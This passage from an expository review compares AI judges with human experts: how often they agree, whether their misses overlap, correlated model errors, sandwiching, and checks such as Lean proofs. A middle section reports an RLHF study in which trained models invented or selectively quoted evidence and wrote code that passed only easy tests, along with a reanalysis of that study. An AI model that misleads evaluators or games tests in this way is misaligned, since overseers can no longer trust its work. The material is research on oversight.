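The AI judge did better in *The Alien Space of Science* (Artiles, Weiss and colleagues, 2026), a study of a method for generating unusual research ideas. An automated system ran small experiments on 40 ideas from four sources and completed 38 reports. GPT-5.5 then compared the reports in pairs.

To check GPT-5.5's verdicts, Artiles and colleagues recruited 50 people online with graduate degrees and expertise in computer science or AI. Five people judged each of ten pairs of reports. GPT-5.5's verdicts matched those of individual people 68% of the time, while two people judging the same pair agreed 58% of the time. GPT-5.5's verdict matched the majority's on eight of the ten pairs.

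The human judges may have found these reports very hard to compare. Five people judged each of ten pairs, which gives 100 comparisons between two people's verdicts on the same pair, and 58 of these agreed. Coin tosses would give 50 agreements on average, with a standard deviation of five, so 58 is not clearly better than chance. However, GPT-5.5 matched 34 of the 50 individual verdicts, which is some evidence that they weren't random, because it would have been unlikely to match that many coin tosses.

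The difference between 68% and 58% is also less impressive than it looks, because a judge can pass the human ceiling just by usually siding with the majority. Given how often these people disagreed, a judge that always sided with the majority would have matched between 72% and 78% of their verdicts. GPT-5.5's 68% is fairly close to that limit, but its confidence interval runs from 54% to 80%.

The researchers then used GPT-5.5's verdicts as evidence for their method. Reports based on the method's ideas had an average rank percentile of 0.633, compared with 0.574 for reports based on Claude's ideas. This is weak evidence that the method's ideas lead to better reports, because there were only ten ideas from each source and the judge was checked on only ten pairs.

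### Forced choices between two good reports

Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, collected a much larger set of 5,651 report pairs, on topics from law to daily life. They generated several reports for each question and kept only the best two, because a model learns little from a comparison with an obviously weak report. Three experts from a pool of 16, all with at least a master's degree, judged each pair and had to pick a winner.

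Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time, with a kappa of about 0.43. The procedure probably helped them agree. Before starting, each expert had to match the researchers' own labels on at least 80% of 20 practice pairs. When one report was better in some ways and worse in others, the experts prioritized answering the question, usefulness, completeness and coherence, in that order. The researchers also reviewed batches in which kappa fell below 0.4.

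Lv and colleagues tested AI judges against the majority verdict of the three experts. When asked to choose between two reports, GPT-5 matched the majority 59.9% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 57.2%. The researchers also used the experts' preferences to train a smaller model to write scoring criteria for each question. A judge using these criteria matched the majority 65.7% of the time. Lv and colleagues describe the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound and say their model closes most of the gap.

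These figures aren't directly comparable, because the 71.4% is agreement between two individual experts, while the AI judges are scored against a majority of three. If the experts are equally accurate and make independent mistakes, 71.4% agreement means that each is right about 83% of the time and the majority about 92% of the time. A perfect judge would then match about 92% of the majority verdicts, and another expert would match about 78%. On the same assumptions, GPT-5 picks the better report about 62% of the time, so it is much further behind the experts than the published comparison suggests.

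### What the four comparisons have in common

| Study | Material | Experts | Two experts agreed | AI judge matched experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hwang and colleagues | Computer science reports from six AI systems | 5 freelancers | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| Zhao and colleagues | Literature reviews by people and nine AI systems | 105 people matched to topics | 86.1% | 60.6% |
| Artiles and colleagues | Reports on small automated experiments | 50 people recruited online | 58% | 68% |
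| Lv and colleagues | The two best reports on each question | 16 trained annotators | 71.4% | 59.9% (GPT-5) |

The four studies calculated agreement between the judge and the experts differently. Hwang and colleagues required their judge to call ties as often as the experts did. Zhao and colleagues gave their judge half credit whenever an expert called a tie or rejected both drafts. In the other two studies, the judge had to pick a winner, but Artiles and colleagues compared its choices with individual experts' verdicts, while Lv and colleagues compared them with majority verdicts.

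The AI judge did much worse than the experts in the two studies with the most human judgments, and did better than them only in the study with the fewest. The judge in that study, GPT-5.5, was the newest of the four. It may be better than the others, but ten pairs are too few to tell. The other three, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Qwen3-235B and GPT-5, date from 2025, so their results may understate what current judges can do.

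### Noise or different values

As with GDPval, experts who disagree about two reports may be making mistakes or may have different priorities. Collecting more verdicts helps only with the mistakes. If the experts have different priorities, the average verdict shows only which view is most popular among those who happened to take part, so a judge that matched it perfectly could still be wrong for many readers.

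One of Zhao and colleagues' examples shows how values can decide a comparison. An expert compared two reviews of research on the brain's dopamine reward system, one by Claude Opus 4.5 and one by Grok 4. The expert thought Claude's had the better structure but preferred Grok's overall. Among other things, the expert objected that Claude's did not explain that researchers have no unified account of how the dopamine circuit works. A student who wanted a clear map of the field might reasonably have chosen Claude's.

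Hwang and colleagues argue that much of the disagreement among their experts has this kind of cause. They compared each expert's medals with their own ratings on the four measures. One expert's medals followed relevance and answer recall most closely, while another's followed citation recall and relevance. But each expert rated reports on at most ten questions, and the questions differed between experts, so some of these apparent differences in taste may be due to the questions or to chance.

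Lv and colleagues' data also suggest that agreement depends partly on what experts value. Kappa was 0.50 for law and 0.48 for science and technology, but only 0.37 for daily life and 0.35 for the arts, where readers have fewer facts to check and can rely more on taste. Their experts also agreed more than Hwang and colleagues' did (kappa of 0.43 versus roughly 0.3), even though Lv and colleagues deliberately chose pairs of similar quality. Lv and colleagues' experts practiced on the same examples and followed a fixed order of priorities, which may have removed some differences in what they valued. Other differences between the studies, such as the range of topics, could also explain the higher agreement.

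But experts also disagree about questions that have little to do with taste. Zhao and colleagues' experts agreed only 55.6% of the time about which draft's citations better supported its claims. This is largely a factual question, and they probably disagreed because they checked different citations or didn't check many. Hwang and colleagues' experts also changed many of their verdicts on relevance when they looked again. The judge's reasoning may have persuaded some of them, but experts who gave up a verdict so easily probably didn't have a firm preference.

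Both causes are probably at work, but these results can't show how much each contributes. Researchers could test this directly by giving experts some of the same pairs again a few weeks later, without showing them their first verdicts or the judge's. If experts repeated 90% of their own verdicts but matched each other on only 70%, most of the disagreement would come from stable differences between them. If they repeated only 70% of their own, noise alone could explain the disagreement. At the average of $31 an hour that Hwang and colleagues paid, repeating 50 of their three-report rankings would cost only about $1,200.

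## Whether experts and AI judges miss the same things

Most of the comparisons so far measure how often experts and AI judges fail, but not whether they fail on the same items. If an expert and an AI judge each miss a third of the errors in a set of reports, together they could miss anywhere from none to a third of them, depending on how much their misses overlap.

### How many errors get past both

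Suppose that an expert misses a share *a* of the errors and an AI judge misses a share *b*. The share that both miss is

*ab* + *r*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*))

where *r* is the correlation between their misses. The first term is the overlap that independent misses would produce. The second term follows from the definition of correlation, which divides the overlap beyond *ab* by the standard deviations of the two judges' misses, √(*a*(1 − *a*)) and √(*b*(1 − *b*)).

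The table works this out for an expert who misses 40% of the errors and an AI judge that misses 30%.

| Correlation of misses | Both miss | At least one finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12% | 88% |
| 0.5 | about 23% | about 77% |
| 0.80 | 30% | 70% |

The correlation here can't be higher than 0.80, because the expert and the AI judge can't both miss more than the 30% of errors that the AI judge misses. At 0.80, the expert misses every error the AI judge misses, so adding the expert finds no more errors. If their misses were independent, adding the expert would raise the share of errors found from 70% to 88%.

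### Hard items and shared wrong answers

Experts and AI judges can miss the same errors simply because some errors are harder to find than others. Suppose half the errors are easy to find and half are hard. The expert misses 10% of the easy ones and 70% of the hard ones, and the AI judge misses 5% and 55%, so overall they miss 40% and 30%. Even if their misses are independent within each half, they miss 19.5% of all the errors in common, rather than the 12% expected if their misses were independent overall. The correlation between their misses is about 0.33.

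This is shared difficulty. In a shared wrong answer, both judges hold the same false belief or fall for the same trick. With shared difficulty, each additional expert in the example has a 30% chance of catching a hard error, whereas more judges with the same false belief would catch nothing. But when the task is to spot errors, the two are hard to tell apart from the verdicts alone, because a judge who misses an error for any reason raises no objection.

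Nakamura and colleagues' text-labelling study is good evidence that people and language models find the same texts difficult. The three researchers, PhD students in political science, labelled 100 texts from each of 14 published studies, for example deciding whether a text was about taxes. Thirteen language models labelled the same texts using the same written instructions. The researchers then set aside one person's labels, checked whether the other two people agreed on each text, and compared the models with the third person.

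In the seven studies where people agreed more, the models matched the third person on about 89% of the texts where the other two agreed and 66% of the texts where they disagreed. In the other seven studies, the figure fell from 81% to 65%. Part of this fall must come from the third person's uncertainty, since even a perfect labeller would match an unsure person less often. But the models also disagreed more with each other on texts that divided people. In the first group of studies, two randomly chosen models gave different labels about 8% of the time when all three people agreed and about 27% of the time when they didn't.

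So people and models find the same texts difficult. The study can't show whether they make the same mistakes, because it has no answer key. The three people had no special training in most of the 14 subjects, so the results apply more to careful readers than to domain experts.

In *CulturalRiddles* (2026), human graders were also more likely to disagree about whether an answer to a riddle was right when two AI judges disagreed about it. The human graders disagreed 27% of the time in those cases, 8.4 times as often as when the AI judges agreed.

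### AI judges that repeat each other's mistakes

There is much stronger evidence that AI models share wrong answers with each other than that they share them with people. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) looked at 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. (This is a different team from the one that compared human and AI reviewers.) When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

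Random picking is a weak baseline for judging agreement on wrong answers, because some wrong answers are more tempting to everyone. The answer key can also be at fault. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 questions that all 37 of its models got wrong. On seven of them, at least 36 models chose the same answer that was marked wrong. Some agreement of this kind came from flawed questions.

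However, neither point easily explains why models from the same company made more similar mistakes, or why more accurate models did so even when they came from different companies. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend among 130 models. An older measure compares only which questions two models get wrong, so two models that get every question wrong count as perfectly alike, even if their answers always differ. Goel and colleagues' measure counts different wrong answers as disagreement and adjusts for the agreement expected by chance between two accurate models.

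They then had nine models judge free-text answers from 39 models without seeing the correct answers. Judges gave higher scores to models that made mistakes like their own, even after accounting for the models' accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model correct 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B correct 67% of the time, although Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions (51% vs. 41%). Choosing a judge from another company doesn't fully remove the bias, because models from different companies can also share mistakes.

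Shared mistakes also reduce the value of a panel. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of *r*, averaging their verdicts removes about as much noise as averaging

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent judges. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 among nine AI judges, which makes them worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 of about 1,000 items, where independent errors would have produced less than one such item. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.21 among ten judges that compared pairs of responses, which makes them worth about 3.5. Using different models helped somewhat. Two judges that differed only in the random seed of their training had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

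*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports that ordinary AI judges repeated most of the confident errors made by two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider. Decision models return a probability for each permitted answer and write no explanation, whereas the ordinary judges reason before they answer. From each of seven sets of essays, dialogues and other texts, the researchers took the 12 wrong verdicts about which Jev was most confident and gave the same items to three ordinary judges. The judges gave Jev's wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96.0%). If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the expected rate would have been 50.3%, based on how often each judge gave that answer to other items with the same criterion and human label. For the Decider's confident errors, the judges gave the same wrong answer in 86.5% of verdicts, compared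 with an expected 47.9%.

But "wrong" here means different from the human rating, and the human raters often disagreed with each other. On the sets with several raters, 62 of Jev's 72 most confident errors were on items where the raters were split, so some may not be errors at all. The human raters may also have followed conventions that the judges never saw. In one set of essays by English learners, 36% of the human ratings were in the top two levels, compared with at most 4.2% for Jev and each of the three ordinary judges. If the raters had learned to reward work that was good for a learner, and the criteria didn't mention this, every AI judge would be marked wrong for the same reason.

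### Why people and AI judges might miss the same errors

Missing context affects both people and models. For example, neither the doctors nor the models recognised the stool test as the planted error. Nakamura and colleagues found that clearer instructions can reduce this shared difficulty. For one labelling task, they rewrote the rules with clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Chance-corrected agreement among the three people rose from about 0.27 to 0.64, and several recent models reached 0.54–0.64 agreement with them. Two small older models did worse with the longer instructions.

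Fluent writing can also hide errors from both experts and AI judges. GPT-4o apparently missed the errors in GPT-4.1's polished legal judgment, and the Polish examiners noticed them only when they read it more closely. People with only a few minutes per item may therefore share this weakness with AI judges more than specialists who take their time do.

Omissions are another type of error that experts and AI judges likely both miss. All seven errors that no AI system found in Litvak's test were omissions, and human reviewers of medical trials also missed most reporting deficiencies. But the human reviewers and AI systems checked different papers, so the overlap is a guess based on the type of error.

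### Training on what evaluators approve

Training can increase the overlap even if people and AI judges start out with different weaknesses. Suppose a developer trains a model until it makes none of the errors the AI judge catches, while its other errors stay the same. With the expert and judge from the first table, 30 of every 100 original errors remain, and the judge finds none of them. If the expert's and judge's misses were independent before training, the expert still misses 40% of the remaining errors. If their correlation was 0.5, the expert now misses about 77%. The expert's skill hasn't changed, but training has removed most of the errors the expert would have found.

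*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment on how reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) affects human evaluators. In RLHF, developers usually train a reward model to imitate people's ratings, then train a language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. Wen and colleagues applied RLHF to two small models, one that answered questions about long stories and one that wrote programs. The programming model's reward depended only on whether its code passed the two easiest tests, because people in a pilot study had mostly checked code by writing a few simple tests.

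The researchers then hired 35 people to check the answers and 10 students with programming experience to check the code. The evaluators had three minutes per answer, far too little to read a story of about 5,000 tokens, and ten minutes per program. Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but evaluators approved more of their output. With a reward model specific to the task, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41.0% to 65.1%. With one based on general chat preferences, it rose from 46.7% to 70.2%. The share of wrong programs they accepted rose by 18 points. The trained models invented or selectively quoted evidence, and wrote code that was harder to read but passed simple tests.

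*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a later reanalysis by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, casts doubt on how far this applies to ordinary training. They inspected the code and found that the training process had cut the stories so short that about 86–88% of the questions were unanswerable. The reward model's input left out the stories entirely. As a result, the language model couldn't learn to answer correctly and the reward model couldn't check its answers. The training process also cut short about a third of the programming prompts.

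Chandna and colleagues repeated the experiment with general chat preferences, using full stories, a newer model and a prompt that let it reason first. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they cut the stories again and kept the newer model, accuracy barely rose above chance, but it did not fall as the reward increased. They did not repeat the tests with human evaluators or retrain a model in the other two settings, so it's unclear how much of the original effect on people would remain.

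Wen and colleagues replied, in the version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, that many training systems cut long inputs short. They said they had withheld the stories to imitate evaluators without time to check long documents. This defence supports the claim that a model may learn to persuade when it can't find the right answer and its evaluator can't check, which is narrower than the original paper's conclusion. The 2024 result does not show that training has the same effect when evaluators have enough information, and Chandna and colleagues' experiment suggests that it may not. The narrower claim still matters for oversight, because evaluators often lack the time or knowledge to check difficult work.

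### Whether explanations help people find errors

*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI's explanation helps people find errors in its answers. Nineteen undergraduates who had passed a maths and reading test judged whether AI answers to competition-style maths problems were correct. Sometimes they saw only the answer, and sometimes they also saw the AI's explanation. They were right 83.6% of the time without the explanation and 80.9% with it. The difference is only about four judgments out of roughly 150 in each condition, so it doesn't show that explanations hurt, but there is no sign that they helped.

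Explanations raised the accuracy of three small AI judges from 55.0% to 84.8% when the judges had to answer immediately. When the judges could first reason about the problem themselves, they reached 85.0% without any explanation, about the same as the students. Explanations seem to help mainly judges who haven't worked through the problem.

Zhu and colleagues also used the AI judges to see how training changes explanations. For Tulu3.1-8B, a small open model, they looked at wrong answers to school maths problems that a judge had accepted before seeing the explanation. When shown the explanation, judges correctly rejected 71.7% of these answers from the model before preference training and 60.2% from the model after it. Across seven models, the most accurate ones tended to give explanations that helped less in catching errors. Better models may make mistakes only on hard questions, where errors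 are harder to catch, so this doesn't necessarily mean that they are more deceptive.

Rewriting the explanations in a simpler or more structured style did not reliably help the judge. On maths problems, pointing out where an explanation conflicted with other attempts at the same problem did help. On factual questions, notes from a stronger model that had checked each claim helped. Both gave the judge new information about the answer.

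### Evidence that they miss different things

The results of Zhu and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of how much the errors of people and AI judges overlap. Half of the 40 answers were right and half were wrong. For answers without explanations, the accuracy of the students and the reasoning AI judges implies a kappa of about 0.47 if their errors were independent and each accepted about half of the answers. The observed kappa was 0.48, so the correlation between their errors was only about 0.02. For answers with explanations, when the judges answered immediately, the observed kappa was 0.50 and the expected kappa was 0.43, which gives a correlation of about 0.13.

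By this estimate, the students and the AI judges made nearly independent mistakes. But the sample is tiny, and the students were not specialists. The researchers also chose half of the answers because an AI judge got them wrong when it gave its verdict immediately, so the overlap may look smaller or larger than it would in a random sample.

People and AI judges also mark different passages as wrong. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), two groups of human annotators and several models marked errors in the same texts. The overlap between the two human groups had an F1 score of only 0.34, where 1 is a perfect match, so people often disagreed with each other too. The overlap between one of those groups and the model Gemma 3 was 0.16. Gemma marked only 85 errors and that group marked 176, which limits the possible overlap. But F1 would still have been about 0.65 if all 85 had matched different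 human marks, so the shorter list doesn't fully explain the low score. Some of the unmatched marks may also have been false alarms rather than errors the other side missed.

The riddles are a clearer example of mistakes that AI judges share with each other but not with people. The two judges shared about two thirds of their errors. Both accepted 9.0% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers that the human graders had rejected, and 6.9% of GPT-5.5's. Each judge also rejected 25–29% of unexpected but valid answers, compared with about 5% of ordinary correct answers. A human grader would probably catch many of these mistakes, but a second AI judge often would not.

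In Kim, Yoon and colleagues' comparison of reviewers, however, an AI reviewer overlapped with a human reviewer about as much as another human did. The astrophysics test also showed that AI systems can differ a good deal from each other when they review whole papers. The high figures from multiple-choice questions may therefore overstate how much AI judges overlap when they search a long document.

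### What researchers have measured directly

The table separates what these studies measured on the same items from what a reader still has to infer about shared misses.

| Source | Measured for people and AI on the same items | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Kim, Yoon and colleagues | How many criticisms they share | Which flaws nobody raised |
| Nakamura and colleagues | Whether the same texts divide them | Which labels are wrong |
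| *CulturalRiddles* | Where they disagree about an answer | Which errors the human graders also missed |
| Zhu and colleagues | How often they agree about answers known to be right or wrong | The exact share of errors that both missed |
| *Real-World Summarization* | How much the passages they mark overlap | Which errors nobody marked |

None of these studies reports how many known errors both domain experts and AI judges missed. The medical test in *MEDEC* comes close, because the doctors and models reviewed many of the same notes and the errors were planted. The first doctor missed about 19% of the flawed notes and Claude 3.5 Sonnet missed 37%. If their misses were independent, the overlap would be about 7% of the flawed notes, but it could be anywhere from 0% to 19%. Comparing their verdicts note by note would show the actual overlap.

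Researchers who review only the cases where people and models disagree can't find the errors they share. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed 46 texts on the minimum wage where GPT-4o or o3-mini disagreed with the human label. In many cases the human label was wrong, and in a few the person and the model were both wrong in different ways. The study did not check the texts where the models agreed with the human labels, though both could have made the same mistake there. Grading proofs against expert verdicts has the same problem.

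## What oversight can rest on where both fail

A developer can't see the errors that get past both its experts and its AI judges, because neither raises an objection. Such errors still do harm. A client may act on a memo that misreads the law, a model may be rewarded in training for flawed work, and a company may release a model because of incorrectly graded tests.

The amount of AI work to check makes oversight harder. According to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to an unreleased model and published 722 of the model's mathematical manuscripts in October 2026. Checking them all in two days would take about 550 specialists working at the rate of First Proof's June referees.

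### Testing oversight against expert verdicts

Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to test oversight methods, called sandwiching, in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021). The name refers to a model whose ability lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. The test has three steps:

1. Researchers choose a task that the model does better than non-experts but that experts can still check.
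2. Non-experts try to get good answers from the model with the oversight method under test, and without help from experts.
3. Experts score the results.

Samuel Bowman and colleagues at Anthropic tried a simple version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022). People answered difficult multiple-choice questions while chatting with an unreliable model. They did better than both the model alone and people without it. The study used answer keys in place of the experts.

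Sandwiching works only if someone knows the right answers. Suppose experts are right on 90% of items and researchers treat their verdicts as the truth. An oversight method that reproduced every expert verdict, including the mistakes, would score 100%, while one that was always right would score 90%, so researchers would choose the worse method. Sandwiching can therefore show whether a method brings non-experts up to the level of experts, but not whether it catches what experts miss.

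### Random errors and shared bias in training

The harm a judge's mistakes do in training depends on whether they are random. Suppose a judge compares pairs of proofs, one complete and the other missing the hardest step. The judge prefers the complete proof 70% of the time, and its mistakes are random. In 1,000 comparisons, the complete proof wins 700 times, give or take 15. Almost a third of the verdicts are wrong, but the overall preference is clear and correct.

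A second judge favors proofs that read smoothly, so it prefers the complete proof only 40% of the time. Collecting more comparisons only makes the wrong conclusion, that the incomplete proof is better, look more certain.

Reward models commonly turn a preference rate *p* into a difference in reward of

ln(*p* / (1 − *p*))

The reward is about 0.85 in favour of complete proofs with the first judge and about 0.41 against them with the second. Random errors shrink the reward for good work but leave it positive. The second judge's bias makes it negative, so training with that judge teaches the model to skip hard steps.

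The second judge could still look better in a validation test. If such pairs make up 10% of the test and the second judge is right on 95% of the others, its overall accuracy is 89.5%, compared with 70% for the first judge. Adding more judges with the same taste wouldn't help, whether they were people or models.

Random errors are a smaller problem for near-equal pairs, because the wrong choice is almost as good as the right one. Subtle errors are more dangerous, because a fluent proof with a missing step can mislead many judges in the same direction.

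### Three views on who should decide

In *Mathematics in the Age of AI* (2026), the mathematician Terence Tao wants human experts to remain the final standard. He thinks journals could use AI tools to filter out submissions with inadequate verification, missing attribution or incoherent writing, but would still need human referees. His reasons go beyond catching errors, because he thinks a proof contributes to mathematics only when other mathematicians understand it and build on it. He would therefore treat a proof that no human can explain as incomplete, even if a computer has verified it.

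Tao also explains why polished AI writing may be harder to referee. A human author often leaves signs of difficulty, such as an apology or an unusually careful lemma, which show the reader where to slow down, and AI editing can remove them. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), OpenAI presented its February attempts and acknowledged that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". But experts miss errors too, and there aren't enough of them to read everything.

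In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025), Nitay Calderon and colleagues propose a test for deciding when an AI judge may replace human annotators. They leave out one annotator at a time and check whether the model or that person agrees better with the rest. The model gets a small allowance because it is cheaper. If it wins against at least half of the annotators, researchers may use it instead of people. This is a sensible test for random errors, but a model that shares the annotators' biases will pass it more easily.

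Sorani and colleagues take a third view, that neither people nor AI judges are enough alone. They describe a "trust spectrum" that runs from numerical checks, through exact computer algebra, to machine-checked proofs, and they recommend using these checks as well as reading the written argument. This view fits the problem of shared errors best, since another check helps most when it fails for different reasons than the others. But someone must still decide what each check has shown.

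### When AI helps people find errors

In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), an early experiment with human–AI teams, Nat McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to criticise code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had just found it. People rated different criticisms of the code, and the researchers used these ratings to train CriticGPT.

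On code with natural errors, evaluators preferred CriticGPT's criticisms to the contractors' in 63% of cases. CriticGPT also caught more bugs than the contractors, but it reported more bugs that didn't exist. Contractors who worked with CriticGPT caught about as many bugs as it did alone, with fewer false alarms. The models are long out of date, but having a model report bugs and people check them still makes sense, because checking a reported bug is usually easier than finding one.

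Mathematicians recently used the same division of labour to check theorem statements. *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026) describes how people translated statements from 50 papers into Lean and reviewed the translations. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then looked for mistakes, and people checked their reports. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 translations. For another seven papers, they found that the published theorem was false as stated because it lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. The human reviewers had missed all of these problems but could confirm them once the models pointed them out.

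*Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports similar successes for OSVerify, an AI proof checker. In each of 11 OpenAI preprints, OSVerify found a nontrivial mistake that the company's internal review had missed. Experts confirmed the mistakes, but the preprints' main conclusions survived revision.

In another case, a mathematician had an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found nothing wrong with an early draft. OSVerify, running on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then found an error. Individual successes like these don't give a detection rate, but they suggest that changing how a model checks a proof can help more than repeating the same kind of check.

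### When people defer to the AI

AI assistance can also make people less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. One group saw correct advice, while the other saw advice with deliberate errors in three cases. The first group's diagnostic accuracy was 84.9% and the second group's was 73.3%, although all the doctors had training in using AI. The second group's accuracy was probably even lower on the three cases with errors, since its advice on the other three was correct.

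Human evaluators may also defer to AI judges. After seeing the AI judge's assessments, the business-case graders usually did not prefer their own scores, and the experts on research reports usually dropped their own verdicts on relevance. Some may have had good reasons, but once a person has seen the AI's verdict, their agreement with it is no longer independent evidence that it is right.

Experts could record their own verdicts before seeing the AI's objections. This would preserve one independent reading and make any later change of mind visible, so someone could check whether the objection was valid. It takes more time than asking the expert to approve the AI's verdict, and it doesn't help with errors that neither notices.

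### Scoring narrow criteria

Another remedy is to replace one broad judgment with many narrow ones. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, describe a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 professional tasks. In one task, an AI agent has to combine maps, building records and elevation data to rank council buildings for solar panels. Experts wrote an average of 71 criteria per task, each stating a value or property the finished work should have.

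Three experts independently marked one piece of AI work for each of 50 tasks. They agreed 99.8% of the time by GDPval's measure, compared with about 71% in GDPval itself. The AI judge, GPT-6 Luna, agreed with the experts 96.2% of the time, with a kappa of 0.91.

This doesn't mean that the MKA experts were better judges, because the tasks were different. GDPval's experts had to weigh everything about two pieces of work, while MKA's experts had to check whether one piece contained a particular figure or label. The MKA researchers also kept only criteria with a weight of 3 or more out of 5, which excludes about half of the benchmark's criteria, and removed some redundant checks that the work had passed. Agreement on the criteria they left out, such as minor formatting requirements, could be different.

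The AI judge's remaining mistakes were mostly lenient. It passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed, and failed 2.1% of those they had passed. If a share *p* of the criteria deserve to pass, the judge will therefore pass about

0.979*p* + 0.071(1 − *p*) = 0.071 + 0.908*p*

The judge gives about 71% to work that deserves 70% and about 62% to work that deserves 60%. If it makes mistakes at the same rate on every model's work, a ten-point difference shrinks to about nine points, but the order stays the same.

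That condition matters when models have similar scores. The AI judge marked all 200 tasks without human experts and gave the best two models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Carbon, overall scores of 73.3% and 71.9%. If the judge passed 12% of the unmet criteria in one model's work and 7% in the other's, that difference alone would create a gap of about 1.4 points. Singh and colleagues do not claim that the two models differ significantly.

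Narrow criteria also move much of the judgment to an earlier stage, when the person writing the list decides what good work has to contain and how much each part matters. In MKA, a second expert reviewed every task, but Singh and colleagues don't report whether two experts working separately would have written similar lists. The business-case graders did write separate lists, and their scores often differed widely.

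A list can also contain mistakes. If it gives the wrong expected value, three experts may agree perfectly and still mark a correct answer wrong. The AI judge in MKA can't easily notice this because it never sees the files that the agent worked from. A report can also meet all 71 criteria and still contain a serious error that nobody thought to list.

### Running code and waiting for results

Some checks don't require anyone to judge how good the work looks. A program either produces the expected output or doesn't, however persuasive its accompanying explanation is. But someone still has to choose the tests. The programming model that Wen and colleagues trained could earn its reward by passing two easy tests, which showed little about whether the program was correct.

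The Ramanujan Challenge shows a similar gap between running code and proving a claim. Its problems were formulas for mathematical constants, which a computer can check to many digits. Just 6% of submissions whose code contained only numerical checks came with a correct written proof, compared with 52% of those whose code used exact algebra. A numerical check can be good evidence that a formula is right without being evidence that its proof is correct. No submission without a Lean formalisation had code that verified the whole argument.

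The AI judges often overrated the code. In 23.6% of their verdicts without the more elaborate procedure, they called the code correct and complete although the human graders had not. The share was only 7.1% for written proofs.

Real outcomes can provide evidence independent of both experts and AI judges. An endoscopy can show whether a patient has an ulcer, and a forecast eventually turns out right or wrong. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how good the advice was, since a patient may recover despite the wrong treatment. Outcomes also come late, and usually only for advice that someone followed. They are more useful for checking a judge's record over many cases than for deciding whether to accept a particular piece of work.

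### Machine-checked proofs

Mathematics offers a faster check. Once someone has written a statement and its proof in Lean, a program verifies that every step follows from earlier steps and accepted axioms. It can't skip a step just because the text reads well, so it catches the kind of error that referees and AI judges miss.

*Studying proof data with proof theory* (2026) reports that only about 42% of the main results in OpenAI's October manuscripts had the protection of a Lean formalisation. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publishing them because a sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others.

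News reports disagree about who found the sign error. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* says OpenAI found it in an internal audit, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. Either way, whatever checks OpenAI made before publication had missed the error.

Even when Lean accepts a proof, the written version may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, give a simple example. The task was to prove that

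x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0

whenever x is at least −1. The researchers gave ChatGPT a false proof, which factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², and asked for a Lean version. At x = 0, the original expression equals 1 but the false factorisation gives −1. ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and returned a valid Lean proof. The theorem is true and Lean verified it, but the proof that the researchers had submitted was still wrong.

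Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's announced solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about equations for fluid flow. To bound a certain function and its first *m* derivatives, the written proof uses *m* + 4 derivatives of another function, but the Lean version needs *m* + 5. The Lean version therefore proves a weaker result and doesn't confirm the written claim. They do not say that the written proof is wrong. OpenAI responded that its models might have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*.

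### A correct proof of the wrong statement

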